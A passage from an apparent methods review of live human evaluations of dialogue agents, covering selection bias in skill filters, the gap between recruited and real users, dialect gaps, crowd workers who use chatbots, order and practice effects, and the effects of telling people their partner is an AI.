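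That result supports the ranking of the two agents, but the rise in success rates is partly an artifact, because the same games determine both a worker's score and the success rate. Suppose that all workers are equally good and each plays once with each agent, winning 46% of games with the new agent and 31% with the old. If we exclude workers who lost both games, about 63% remain, and their success rate is 73% with the new agent and 49% with the old. Both rates rise, and the gap between them grows from 15 points to 24, only because the filter keeps workers who were lucky.

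In an appendix, Fried and colleagues repeated the analysis but measured each worker's skill only by their win rate in games with other workers. The new agent again did better than the old one at every level. This is stronger evidence than the first analysis, because a lucky win with an agent can no longer help a worker pass the filter.

The second definition also revealed a weakness hidden by the overall averages. Across all workers, the new agent did as well as a human partner (46.0% against 45.0%). But workers who often succeeded with other people succeeded much less often with the agent. Fried and colleagues conclude that the agent was not yet as good a partner as a person. On this view, the averages looked equal because they included many workers who did poorly with anyone.

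The conclusion is plausible, but the method exaggerates the gap. Games between workers still determine who passes the filter, so luck still inflates the success rate of human pairs but no longer inflates the agents'. Suppose again that workers are equally skilled and win 45% of their games with people and 46% with the agent. If each plays two games with people, about one in five will win both. Selecting those workers makes their success rate with people 100%, while their success rate with the agent is still 46%. The graph would then show a gap of 54 points between two almost equally good partners.

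This effect is larger when each worker has played fewer games. Researchers can avoid it by measuring skill in one set of games and success in another. For example, workers could play a few practice games with each other before the study, or researchers could use half of each worker's games with people for the score and the other half for the comparison.

### The second study

Chiu, Vaduguru and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Planning and Code Generation for Grounded Dialogue*, built an agent called SPC. It uses GPT-4 to turn the partner's message into a few lines of code that check which dots fit the description. SPC uses the result to update its estimate of which dots the partner can see. It then asks the question it expects to reduce its uncertainty the most, using a fixed template such as "Do you see a pair of dots, where…". When it estimates that the chance of success is above 80%, it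 proposes a dot and ends the game.

Chiu and colleagues compared SPC with Fried and colleagues' 2021 agent, the best until then. They had each agent play 200 games with a copy of itself, on boards with four shared dots. SPC succeeded in 84.0% of games and the 2021 agent in 63.5%. They also tried GPT-4 on its own, with two complete human games as examples, and it succeeded in only 19.0%. They thought the two GPT-4 copies agreed too readily, settling on a dot without checking it properly. They left GPT-4 out of the live test because of its low score.

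For the live test, 19 workers recruited on Mechanical Turk played on 100 boards with four shared dots. They earned $1.00 per game, plus a $0.15 bonus for winning. A game took about four minutes, so the pay came to roughly $15 an hour. The 287 completed games would have cost about $400 in pay, which is cheap for a live evaluation and is one reason to use a short game.

| Worker's partner | Success rate | Games | Average turns per game | Average words per message from the worker |
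|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPC | 68.8% | 96 | 7.77 | 6.95 |
| The 2021 agent | 55.6% | 117 | 6.61 | 9.62 |
| Another worker | 67.6% | 74 | 5.03 | 15.06 |

SPC beat the 2021 agent by 13.2 points and did about as well as a human partner, but each of these rates is quite uncertain because there were so few games.

People wrote less than half as many words per message to SPC as they did to each other, and their median message to SPC was four words long. SPC mostly asks yes-or-no questions, and many people presumably just answered them. Chiu and colleagues suggest that the games took longer because these short replies gave the agent less information. People may still have had less to do in games with SPC, although someone counting only turns would conclude the opposite. If workers sent half of the messages in each game, they typed about 27 words per game to SPC and about 38 to another worker.

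These short replies also help explain why self-play was too optimistic. Two copies of SPC give each other a steady amount of information with every message, and they finished in 4.83 turns on average. SPC's own estimates seem to have suited a copy of itself better than they suited people. It ends a game when it thinks success is more than 80% likely, and in self-play it did succeed 84.0% of the time. With people it succeeded 68.8% of the time, so it was probably too confident about what they meant. (Some of those games may have ended because the person chose first, in which case SPC's threshold was not to blame.)

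Chiu and colleagues also ranked workers by skill, scoring them only on their games with other people. SPC's success rate rose with its partner's skill, while the 2021 agent's stayed about the same. Luck in the games between workers cannot produce this difference, because neither agent's games counted toward the score. The difference suggests that SPC could use what a good player told it and the 2021 agent mostly could not. As in 2021, skilled workers did better with each other than with either agent, but that comparison has the same flaw as before. The 19 workers played only 74 games with each other, or about eight each, so luck could easily have moved someone from the middle of the ranking to the top.

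### One agent, two groups of partners

The 2021 agent's success rate in self-play games barely changed between the studies, from 62.4% to 63.5%, but with human partners it rose from 46.0% to 55.6%. Pairs of workers improved even more, from 45.0% to 67.6%, matching the coached players in the corpus without any reported coaching.

The studies do not show why the second group of workers was better. These workers earned more than three times as much per game and had plenty of practice, averaging 19 games each. The 19 people may also simply have been good at the task.

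Whatever the cause, the change affects two claims readers might take from these papers. The first is that the 2021 agent performs as well as a human partner. In 2021 both succeeded in about 45% of games, but in 2023 the agent was 12 points behind. This fits the skill analysis in the first study, which suggested that better players would benefit more from playing with each other than with the agent. A claim that an agent "matches human performance" is therefore incomplete without a description of the humans.

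SPC's gain within the 2023 study was 13 points. Comparing its 68.8% with the 46.0% in the earlier paper would put the gain at nearly 23 points, but the extra ten come from the change in partners and conditions, or from chance. Chiu and colleagues avoided this mistake by paying for 117 new games with an agent that already had a published live result.

### What the cheaper tests got right

The table shows all the comparisons, using only boards with four shared dots for self-play and live games. Chiu and colleagues did not run the corpus test.

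| Test | Earlier agent | Newer agent | Absolute gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, corpus (final choice) | 69.3% | 83.3% | 14.0 points | 20% |
| 2021, self-play | 50.7% | 62.4% | 11.7 points | 23% |
| 2021, live | 30.6% | 46.0% | 15.4 points | 50% |
| 2023, self-play | 63.5% | 84.0% | 20.5 points | 32% |
| 2023, live | 55.6% | 68.8% | 13.2 points | 24% |

The newer agent ranked first in every test, but the success rates were much less reliable than the ranking. Self-play overestimated live success by 8 to 20 points, depending on the agent and the study, so researchers can't predict the result with people by subtracting a fixed amount.

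The size of the gain did not carry over from self-play to live games either. In 2021 the gain was larger with people than in self-play, and in 2023 it was smaller. The relative gain more than doubled from self-play to live games in the first study and shrank by a quarter in the second. Much of the doubling came from a lower baseline. The absolute gain in 2021 grew by less than four points, to 15.4 points, but the old agent's success rate fell from 50.7% in self-play to 30.6% with people. If that rate had stayed at 50.7%, the same 15.4 points would have been a relative gain of 30%.

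The agreement on the ordering is also weaker evidence for self-play than it looks. It rests on two pairs of agents, each separated by more than ten points in self-play, and agents with closer scores would be much harder to rank correctly. The researchers also used self-play to decide which agents to test with people. Fried and colleagues chose the version that had done best in self-play, and Chiu and colleagues dropped GPT-4 because it had done badly. GPT-4 apparently agreed too easily, which is disastrous when the partner does the same but might matter less with a person who checks. Since no agent that failed in self-play was tested with people, the two studies cannot show how often self-play rejects an agent that people would have played well with.

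## Who should the human partners be?

The 2021 OneCommon agent's success rate rose by almost ten points when a second research group tested it with different workers. Ideally, the partners would be the agent's eventual users, but they are hard to reach before it is deployed, so researchers usually recruit other people.

| Partners | Main cost | Whom the result is likely to describe |
|---|---|---|
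| Laboratory volunteers, often students or colleagues | Weeks of recruiting, and a researcher's time in each session | Patient people who follow instructions |
| Crowd workers | A small payment per conversation, plus screening | People used to online tasks, with a goal someone gave them |
| Experts | Scarce and expensive time | Other experts |
| Real users with their own goals | A service reliable enough to offer to the public | The users of that service |

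*Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users* (Ai, Raux and colleagues, 2007) reviewed 15 experiments with spoken dialogue systems. They had between 10 and 72 participants, mostly students or colleagues, and only one used a market research company to find likely users. In *Towards Proactive Information Probing* (2026), an even smaller group of six people played customers, and each had five conversations with each chatbot. That makes 30 conversations per chatbot, but one unusual participant would account for a sixth of them.

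### Recruited callers and real callers

Some of the best evidence on whether recruits behave like real users comes from Let's Go, a Carnegie Mellon University telephone system that gave out Pittsburgh bus times. The transport authority redirected its callers to the system at night and on weekends, so researchers could study people who actually wanted bus times.

Ai and colleagues compared 200 of these calls with 102 calls by 39 people recruited at the University of Pittsburgh. The recruits came to a laboratory, tried the system for two minutes, and phoned it from a landline to ask about three assigned trips. The completion rate was 80.7% for recruits and 67% for real callers. A call counted as complete if the system collected enough information to search the timetable and told the caller the result. The software determined this from its own logs, so a call could count as complete even if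 the system had misheard the stop.

The recruits seem to have been more patient, since they said more in each turn and stayed on the line for more turns. Real callers interrupted and asked for help more often. Most real callers opened with a route number, apparently because they knew their bus and needed only the time, while recruits often started with a place. In the real calls, 20% of opening turns contained only background noise, compared with 2% in the laboratory. Patience and a quiet line would both make a laboratory result too optimistic, though the study cannot show how much each contributed.

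Some systems can lose more points than others with real callers, which can change their ranking, so recruits are not always good enough even for ranking systems. Black, Burger and colleagues found such a case in *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010*. Four teams provided systems for the Let's Go line. Speech researchers from around the world called all four with assigned trips, and the three most stable systems then took turns answering the public, two days at a time, in July and August 2010.

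| | System 1 | System 3 | System 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, researchers calling | 64.9% | 89.4% | 74.6% |
| Success rate, real callers | 60.3% | 64.6% | 71.9% |
| Word error rate, researchers calling | 38.4% | 27.9% | 27.5% |
| Word error rate, real callers | 43.8% | 42.5% | 35.7% |

System 3 did much better than System 4 with researchers but worse with the public. Both differences are larger than chance would usually produce. System 3 wrongly told callers that there was no bus or that it didn't cover the route in about 18% of calls from the public and in none from researchers. Another 14% of the public's calls to System 3 ended without any answer.

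The likely reason is speech recognition. System 3's word error rate (roughly, the number of words it got wrong per 100 spoken) rose by almost 15 points with real callers, and System 4's by about eight. System 4 asked for one piece of information at a time, which probably made the answers easier to recognize. Black and colleagues suggest that researchers depended less on this guidance than real callers did. The researchers' results were therefore misleading about the design feature that mattered most to the public.

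Testing on real callers has its own difficulties. The teams had to keep up with timetable changes that the transport authority often announced only a few days ahead. Two of the systems could handle only one call at a time, so some callers got a busy signal. Outcomes are also harder to interpret, because a caller who hung up before getting an answer counted as a failure even if the bus had just arrived. Black and colleagues used the researchers' calls as a safety check before exposing the public to the systems, and this excluded the fourth system, which often failed to connect. Recruits are well suited to such checks even when their calls predict the final ranking poorly.

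### Crowd workers and local volunteers

Crowd workers are cheaper than laboratory volunteers, but no researcher watches them. *Real user evaluation of spoken dialogue systems using Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Jurčíček, Keizer and colleagues, 2011) tested whether this matters. The researchers had 140 Mechanical Turk workers phone three versions of a restaurant guide, and compared the results with an earlier trial in which 17 people in Cambridge, England, had called the same versions with a researcher present. Despite the paper's title, everyone in both groups was pursuing an assigned goal, such as finding a cheap Chinese restaurant in the centre, rather than looking for a restaurant for themselves.

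The versions differed in how many interpretations of the caller's words they considered and in whether they phrased replies with fixed templates or a learned method. Each cell below gives the success rate with Mechanical Turk workers, then with Cambridge volunteers.

| Version | Caller reported success | Assigned goal met | Goal the caller actually expressed met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several interpretations, templates | 64.3%, 65.3% | 28.8%, 46.7% | 44.8%, 42.0% |
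| One interpretation, templates | 67.4%, 62.0% | 36.7%, 38.9% | 51.5%, 42.5% |
| Several interpretations, learned phrasing | 56.2%, 60.4% | 37.7%, 49.5% | 55.9%, 55.7% |

On assigned goals, the first version did 18 points worse with crowd workers. But people often forgot part of the assignment, such as asking for the postcode, and the system then failed for not supplying information they hadn't requested. When Jurčíček and colleagues scored what callers actually asked for, the first version did slightly better with crowd workers, and all three versions ranked in the same order in both groups. An unsupervised study should report this second score but keep the first, since a caller may drop a request because the system keeps misunderstanding it.

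The choice of measure affected the ranking more than the choice of people did. In both groups, the version with learned phrasing met more expressed goals than any other version, but its callers were the least likely to report success.

Each call cost $0.20 on Mechanical Turk and $0.80 in Cambridge, where recruiting also took several weeks. The crowd workers made about 120 calls a day, but half of them made fewer than three calls and three people made more than 40 each. Jurčíček and colleagues point out that a few enthusiasts can dominate the average opinion. Capping the number of conversations per person would prevent this and limit the effect of practice on the result.

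### Dialect, age and country

People on the same platform can also get very different results from an agent. Seshadri and colleagues recruited nine groups, defined by dialect and age in the United States and by country elsewhere. Most groups had about 40 people, but the group of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) speakers aged 55 or over had only 22. The agent was always GPT-4o, and each participant received four of the 18 τ-bench shopping tasks, two harder and two easier.

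| Participants | Success rate | Average gap from simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 points |
| AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 points |
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
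| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The dialect gap remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, with the odds of success about 1.8 times as high for speakers of Standard American English. The gap also grew with age, from eight points among the youngest participants to almost 19 among the oldest. Differences between countries were small and not statistically significant, but groups of 40 are too small to rule out a gap of several points.

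The cause of the dialect gap is less clear. The agent took the right kind of action with the wrong details, such as the wrong replacement item, in 39.0% of conversations with AAVE speakers and 25.2% of those with Standard American English speakers. Yet the two groups differed little in the length of their conversations or messages. The study kept only white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of AAVE, and left out people who reported a mixture, so its results can't be attributed to dialect alone. All participants read their tasks in Standard English, so some errors may have started with the instructions rather than the agent.

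The last column of the table measures how well simulated users stood in for each group. The five self-play runs per task gave six levels of difficulty, from no successes to five. At each level *i*, Seshadri and colleagues took the difference between the success rates with people and with simulated users, ignored its sign, and averaged:

$$\text{gap} = \sum_i w_i \left| s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}} \right|$$

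The weight *w* is the share of the human conversations at that level. On this measure, simulated users were a worse substitute for AAVE speakers and Indian participants than for speakers of Standard American English. The plain averages show the same pattern for the two American groups. The agent succeeded on 50.0% of the 18 tasks with simulated users, nearly the same as its rate with speakers of Standard American English and more than ten points above its rate with AAVE speakers.

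The measure exaggerates the gaps somewhat, because it counts chance differences in either direction as error. With 40 people and 160 conversations, even a perfect simulated user would typically show a gap of about five points. The two-point difference between Kenya and Nigeria therefore means little.

Sorting tasks by only five attempts causes another problem. American participants succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where the agent had failed all five attempts with simulated users. Seshadri and colleagues take this as a sign that simulation underestimates success on hard tasks. But an agent that completes a task 20% of the time has about a one in three chance of failing five times in a row, so it would probably have done better on some of those tasks in a second round with the same simulated user.

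The simulated user's model mattered about as much as the human partner's dialect. Over all 115 retail tasks, the agent's success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, a difference of nearly nine points. (The newer model may have seen the tasks in training.)

Seshadri and colleagues chose GPT-4o partly because it came out in May 2024, a month before τ-bench, so it could not have trained on the tasks. It is now a very old model. A current agent would presumably succeed more often with every group, but the dialect gap might shrink, persist or grow, and the researchers tested no other agent for comparison.

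### Borrowing a result from another group of people

Differences between partners make it risky to compare a new agent's success rate with one from an earlier paper. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Joint System-Wise Optimization for Pipeline Goal-Oriented Dialog System*, recruited 20 people to test booking agents on MultiWOZ tasks, with 100 conversations per agent. Their new agent succeeded in 78% of conversations. They reported 62% for an older rule-based agent, but took that figure from another group's 2020 evaluation. They say the older agent scored below 62% with their own 20 people, but don't give its exact success rate.

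The reported 16-point gain is smaller than the gain observed because it uses the higher of the old agent's two scores, which favors the old agent. Readers still can't calculate the gain for one consistent group of people. The two evaluations may also have differed in more than their partners, so the drop below 62% doesn't isolate the partners' effect.

### What screening, pay and consent select for

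Researchers often screen crowd workers before a study, which makes sense when they are hiring judges. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023) looked for reliable raters of article summaries. They admitted only workers in the United States who had completed more than 1,000 jobs on Mechanical Turk with an approval rate of at least 99%. Even so, 62 of the first 200 failed an attention check. Only 26 made at most one mistake in the qualification test, and 12 of those finished the roughly hour-long task that followed. The process cost $514, or about $43 for each of those 12 workers.

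These 12 raters agreed with each other more than three researchers did on the same task, but their ratings matched expert judgments less closely than Zhang and colleagues had hoped. One of them usually submitted ratings in less time than it takes to read the article. The tests were therefore better at finding people who would finish the work than people who would rate accurately.

For conversation partners, strict screening can do more harm, because it removes participants whose mistakes a better agent might catch. The skill filter in the first OneCommon study was useful because the researchers also reported results for everyone. Researchers can reasonably check beforehand that participants speak the language and have working equipment, but screening for skill at the task is reasonable only if the intended users will be skilled too.

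A study's technical requirements can affect who takes part in ways researchers don't intend. Jurčíček and colleagues first asked workers to call over the internet with a headset, and most who did were outside the United States and spoke little English. When the researchers switched to a toll-free American phone number, every worker was a native speaker. Seshadri and colleagues asked participants to download a log of each conversation and upload it to a form. People who are uncomfortable with computers are more likely to drop out at such a step, and they may also have the most trouble with the agent.

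Pay affects who signs up and how hard they try. Zhang and colleagues' qualification test paid about $2 an hour, which people with better options would presumably turn down. Seshadri and colleagues paid the same amount in every country, which treats participants equally but offers a stronger incentive where wages are lower. In Nigeria, where Prolific was not readily available, they relied on participants to recruit people they knew, who are likely to have similar backgrounds.

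Consent also affects who takes part, because people who dislike AI can decline. In the experiment described in *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), some online discussion groups included AI agents and others had only people. The consent form told everyone, including people assigned to the all-human groups, that AI agents might take part. Anyone unwilling to talk to an AI could therefore leave before the groups diverged, which keeps the comparison fair. However, the results provide little evidence about people who refuse, and a company that puts an agent on its only customer-service line will have to serve them too.

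### Partners who use AI

A crowd worker can also paste the agent's messages into a chatbot and send back its replies. The evaluation then unintentionally tests the agent with a simulated user, which could raise the success rate. Zhou and colleagues' agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. If language models had written the customer's side of 9% of the human conversations, the measured rate would have risen by about a point, and if they had written it in 80% of them, the rate would have reached about 75%.

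Estimates of how common this is differ partly because they count different things. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between people who get help from a language model and agents that take surveys on their own. One coauthor works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

Fully automated participants seem to be rare on the better platforms. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) covers 5,200 survey respondents from ten platforms. A detection tool flagged 11–16% of those on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% anywhere else, and the flagged answers looked more like those of scripted bots than of language models. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), the tool had flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and none of the 124 completed by people. However,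 Prolific built the tool and funded the study, and the political scientist Sean Westwood objected that outsiders cannot check the results because they have no access to the tool.

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026) reports that between 6% and 41% of online participants failed its tests for AI, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some of those who failed online may have been people using a chatbot or not paying attention. Even a false-alarm rate of 2.4% is a problem when agents are rare. If ten of 1,000 participants are agents, a test that catches all ten will also flag about 24 people, so most of the participants it removes will be human.

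People who get help from a chatbot are probably a bigger concern. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, who all used ChatGPT at least weekly, with the 712,930 submissions they made to more than 127,000 studies. About 68% used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it contributed to only 1% of submissions. The most frequent 5% of users accounted for 64% of these assisted submissions. The figures don't include use of other chatbots.

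That 1% is an average over all kinds of studies, and the rate can be much higher in studies that require writing. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (2026) reports that about 9% of 928 Prolific participants submitted answers they had apparently not written themselves. Sehgal and colleagues also found that ChatGPT use was more common in longer, better-paid studies. Live evaluations require a lot of typing and often last most of an hour, so their rate is probably above 1%.

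The platform makes a large difference here too. In surveys from July and August 2025, *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) flagged under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk for AI use. None of the 50 Prolific participants who were asked not to use AI were flagged, but the groups were small enough that the improvement could be due to chance. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced the use of language models but made the answers worse.

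Xu and Malkin found that records of typing and pasting detect such help fairly reliably. The method suits live evaluations because participants write in a chat window that the researchers control. A long message that appears after two keystrokes almost certainly came from somewhere else, though someone could avoid detection by retyping a chatbot's reply. Judging by style is riskier because researchers may exclude customers who simply write well. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) reports that 44 of 100 researchers had noticed answers written by language models, and most of the 44 pointed to an AI-like writing style.

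Platforms currently do little to discourage workers from using chatbots. Workers in Sehgal and colleagues' data were paid for 99.6% of the submissions that ChatGPT helped with, including all 60 decided cases in which the instructions clearly prohibited AI. Prolific's detector for this kind of help checks only open-ended answers, but about half of the affected submissions involved ratings, multiple choice or other short answers. A participant could therefore hold the conversation unaided and still use a chatbot to fill in the satisfaction survey, so researchers should log activity on the survey page as well as in the chat.

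## How do the rules of the session change the result?

After recruiting participants, researchers decide which agent each person talks to, what task the person has, what they know about their partner, and how the chat works. Each choice can change the success rate even if the agent stays the same.

### Assignment and order

Random assignment, which the first OneCommon study also used, keeps one agent from getting the better players. *CB2* (Sharf, Gul and Artzi, 2023) tested an agent in a card-collecting game and randomly assigned workers to play either with the agent (188 games) or with another person (187 games). Pairs with the agent averaged 3.15 points and human pairs 6.69. Agents should also face the same tasks, or random draws from the same set. CB2 generates a new map for every game, which is acceptable because differences in map difficulty average out over enough games.

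Researchers can give each person one agent or several. With one agent each, nothing carries over from one agent to the next, but differences between people add noise. With several, researchers can compare the agents within each person and need fewer people, but the order of the agents matters. For example, if people succeed in 50% of first conversations and 60% of second ones because they have learned the task, an agent that always comes second will score 10 percentage points higher than an equally good agent that always comes first.

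| Order | Agent A | Agent B | Apparent gain for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone meets A first | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| 80% of people meet A first | 52% | 58% | 6 points |
| Half of the people meet A first | 55% | 55% | None |

The usual remedy is to balance the order. In a test of voice agents in *Thinking While Speaking* (2025), 18 people each went through three conditions, and each condition came first for six people, second for six and third for six. In *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, Suhr and Artzi (2022) gave each worker a random order of agents to cycle through.

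Balancing the order of the agents does not make the comparison fair if people learn more from one agent than from the other. Suppose a first conversation with agent A raises a person's success rate in the next conversation from 50% to 70%, while a first conversation with agent B has no effect. People who start with A succeed 50% of the time with A and then 70% with B. People who start with B succeed 50% of the time with both. B averages 60% and A 50%, although people did equally well with either agent in their first conversation. Researchers can detect this by reporting the results of first conversations separately.

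### Scripted goals and people's own goals

A script gives every agent the same task and makes success easy to define. But someone has already decided what the customer wants, put it into words, and checked that a correct outcome exists. A real traveller might start by asking for "somewhere warm in March", realise they dislike long flights only when the agent suggests one, and give up on a beach holiday after seeing the price. Scripts therefore do little to test how well an agent clarifies a vague request or copes when the customer changes their mind.

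Scripts should usually make success rates too high, but they can also lower them when people forget part of the assignment, as Jurčíček and colleagues' callers did. Other participants may paste the whole script into the chat. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) prevented this in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* by disabling copying from the task description. Instructions about how to converse can also affect the result, and Smith and colleagues give the example of asking people to be adversarial.

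*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) used tasks closer to people's real goals. It recruited 99 people with relevant expertise or a practical need to plan a trip, analyse a table of data, or write the related-work section of a research paper. They worked with a GPT-4o agent across 150 sessions. An agent also worked alone from each person's opening request. People preferred the joint result to the agent's solo result for 86% of the travel plans, 74% of the data analyses and 66% of the related-work sections. The opening request evidently left out things that mattered to its writer, although people may also favour a plan they helped to make.

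Satisfaction was lowest for the related-work task, at 3.06 out of 5. People had strong views on how to organize the papers and often had to direct the agent step by step. A participant working from a script would probably have accepted any sensible arrangement.

None of this measures how many points a script adds. The Pittsburgh bus calls don't either, because the real callers and the recruits differed in more ways than whether the trip was their own. A cleaner test would recruit people who all need to plan a trip, then randomly assign half to plan their own and half to plan a stranger's from a script. If researchers have to use a script, they can at least include a change of mind, such as a note halfway through that changes the travel dates.

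### Practice and adaptation

Much of the evidence on practice comes from a game called CerealBar. *Executing Instructions in Situated Collaborative Interactions* (Suhr, Yan and colleagues, 2019) introduced the game, and CB2 is a later version. A leader sees the whole map and types instructions to a follower, who normally sees only what is ahead but can take more steps per turn. The pair scores a point for each set of three cards that differ in colour, shape and number. Leaders can also collect cards, so they can make up for a weak follower by doing more themselves.

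Leaders in the 2019 study averaged 8.5 words per instruction to the agent and 12.3 to human followers. They scored 6.2 points per game with the agent and 12.7 with people. OneCommon players also shortened their messages to SPC, and people in the DeepMind study gave weaker agents easier requests.

To find out whether practice raises success, researchers have to retest an old agent unchanged. Suhr and Artzi trained a CerealBar follower over 11 rounds, using leaders' signals of approval and disapproval during play. They then randomly assigned leaders to the first or latest agent without telling them which. Kojima, Suhr and Artzi (2021), in *Continual Learning for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior*, ran a similar check after 14 rounds in which the agent wrote instructions and people followed them.

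Two other studies tracked pairs without retraining any agent. Effenberger, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of Language Change in Collaborative Instruction Following*, examined four months of CerealBar games between people. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, paired students with another student or GPT-5, and the partners took turns describing and identifying ambiguous figures for 50 rounds.

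| Who played | Measure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with Suhr and Artzi's first agent, unchanged | Instructions carried out correctly | 66.7% | 70.4% |
| People with Suhr and Artzi's retrained agents | Instructions carried out correctly | 66.7% | 82.1% |
| People with Kojima and colleagues' first agent, unchanged | Instructions that led to the intended result | 44.8% | 45.1% |
| People with Kojima and colleagues' retrained agents | Instructions that led to the intended result | 44.8% | 79.4% |
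| Two people, CerealBar | Points per game | 3.8 | 12.3 |
| Two people, figures | Correct choices | 81% | 93% |
| A person and GPT-5, figures | Correct choices | 54% | About 70% |
| Two copies of GPT-5, figures | Correct choices | 56% | 99% |

Suhr and Artzi attribute roughly 20% of their improvement to people adapting. That share is uncertain, because the first agent's rise of 3.7 points was measured on samples of 800 and 400 instructions and could be chance. Their final comparison is sound either way, because both agents worked with equally experienced leaders. The latest agent carried out 83.6% of instructions correctly, 13.2 points more than the first.

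Part of the adaptation was a change in what leaders asked for. Over the 11 rounds, the share of instructions that named several cards fell from 6.5% to 3.7%, and the share that named exactly one rose from 81.5% to 88.7%. Researchers who only compare each round with the one before can mistake easier requests for a better agent.

Human partners' practice made no visible difference to how well Kojima and colleagues' first agent performed. Presumably a human leader can reword an instruction that an agent tends to misunderstand, but a human follower cannot correct a wrong instruction from the agent.

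The largest change was among human pairs in CerealBar, whose average score more than tripled. Some of the increase came from selection, because Effenberger and colleagues left out games by inexperienced players from the later months. Even so, an agent could seem nearly as good as human pairs from the first weeks but much worse than those from the last. Leaders also gave other people longer instructions, up from 11.9 words to 14.1, as they put more tasks into each one. Short messages are therefore not a reliable sign that a pair has learned to work together.

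In Jones and colleagues' experiment, people paired with GPT-5 improved by about 16 points but remained far behind human pairs. A test that ended after ten rounds would have missed the improvement. How much practice to allow depends on the agent's purpose. Most customers who return a parcel are new to the shop's agent, so their first conversations matter most. For an agent that someone will use at work every day, the tenth session is more informative than the first.

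### Telling people that the partner is a machine

People may treat a partner differently when they know it is a program. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, an early experiment with bots in a cooperation game. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human-Machine Interactions*, people cooperated more with bots that posed as humans, and less when the bots revealed that they were bots.

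Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, tested the effect of the AI label alone. All 2,234 participants were human, but the screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI". Groups of three divided 12 points, and any two could agree on a split that left out the third. In mixed groups, participants labelled "AI" earned about 18% less per round than those labelled "Human" (£0.73 against £0.88). The gap did not clearly shrink over ten rounds, and it also appeared when the instructions described the AI as acting for a person.

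Conversation may remove this penalty. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. People cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49% of rounds without chat and 84% when they could chat once before each match. With chat before every round, they cooperated about eight percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person, though this difference was borderline and had faded by the last three matches. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports no detectable effect of the label when people saw only anonymous totals for their group.

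The label can also make people more helpful. In *Perceived Teammate Identity* (Getu, Ivanova-Stenzel and colleagues, 2026), participants could make up for the shortfalls of program-controlled teammates. They put in about one-third less effort when the teammate had human-like cues than when it was labelled artificial, although it behaved the same way. If customers react like this, telling them they are dealing with a program could raise the success rate.

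These experiments measured cooperation, earnings and effort, so their percentages are not success rates. The penalty found in bargaining may be small or absent when someone is returning a parcel, because they have nothing to gain by exploiting the shop's agent.

Leaders in the CerealBar and CB2 studies were told that their follower might be a person or a program, but not which. This uncertainty may be enough to remove the effect of the label. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who were unsure whether their partner was a person or an AI behaved as they did with a human.

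Participants often work out whether their partner is an AI. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, 83% of those with a GPT-5 partner thought it was an AI, compared with 12% of those with a human partner. In a second experiment, GPT-5 was instructed to write short, humanlike descriptions, and 59% of its partners thought it was a person. These pairs were still less accurate than human pairs, so recognizing the AI cannot explain the whole gap in accuracy.

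Hiding the partner's identity can also make it harder for people to learn from experience how humans and bots behave. Jiang (2025) had people choose partners in mixed groups of humans and bots. The bots were more generous, but people did not prefer them when identities were hidden, because they attributed some of the bots' behaviour to humans and some of the humans' behaviour to bots. If the finished service will tell customers that they are talking to a program, evaluators should tell participants too. When comparing two agents, evaluators should give participants the same information about both, and can ask them at the end who they thought their partner was.

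### Delay, interruption and pay

Tan and colleagues had 240 people use GPT-4o for writing or advice tasks, with every reply starting after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The delay had no detectable effect on how many prompts people sent or how often they copied the answers. But people rated the two-second replies less thoughtful, at 5.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 6.1 for the slower ones. Some took the wait as a sign that the AI was thinking.

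*Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) found that slower replies reduced trust and willingness to continue, and 25 of 54 participants gave speed as a reason for choosing their favourite agent. These results may differ from Tan's because of the kind of conversation or because of how participants were assigned to delays. Each of Tan's participants experienced only one delay, while people in the virtual-agent study could compare several agents. Speed is therefore likely to affect ratings more when each person talks to more than one agent.

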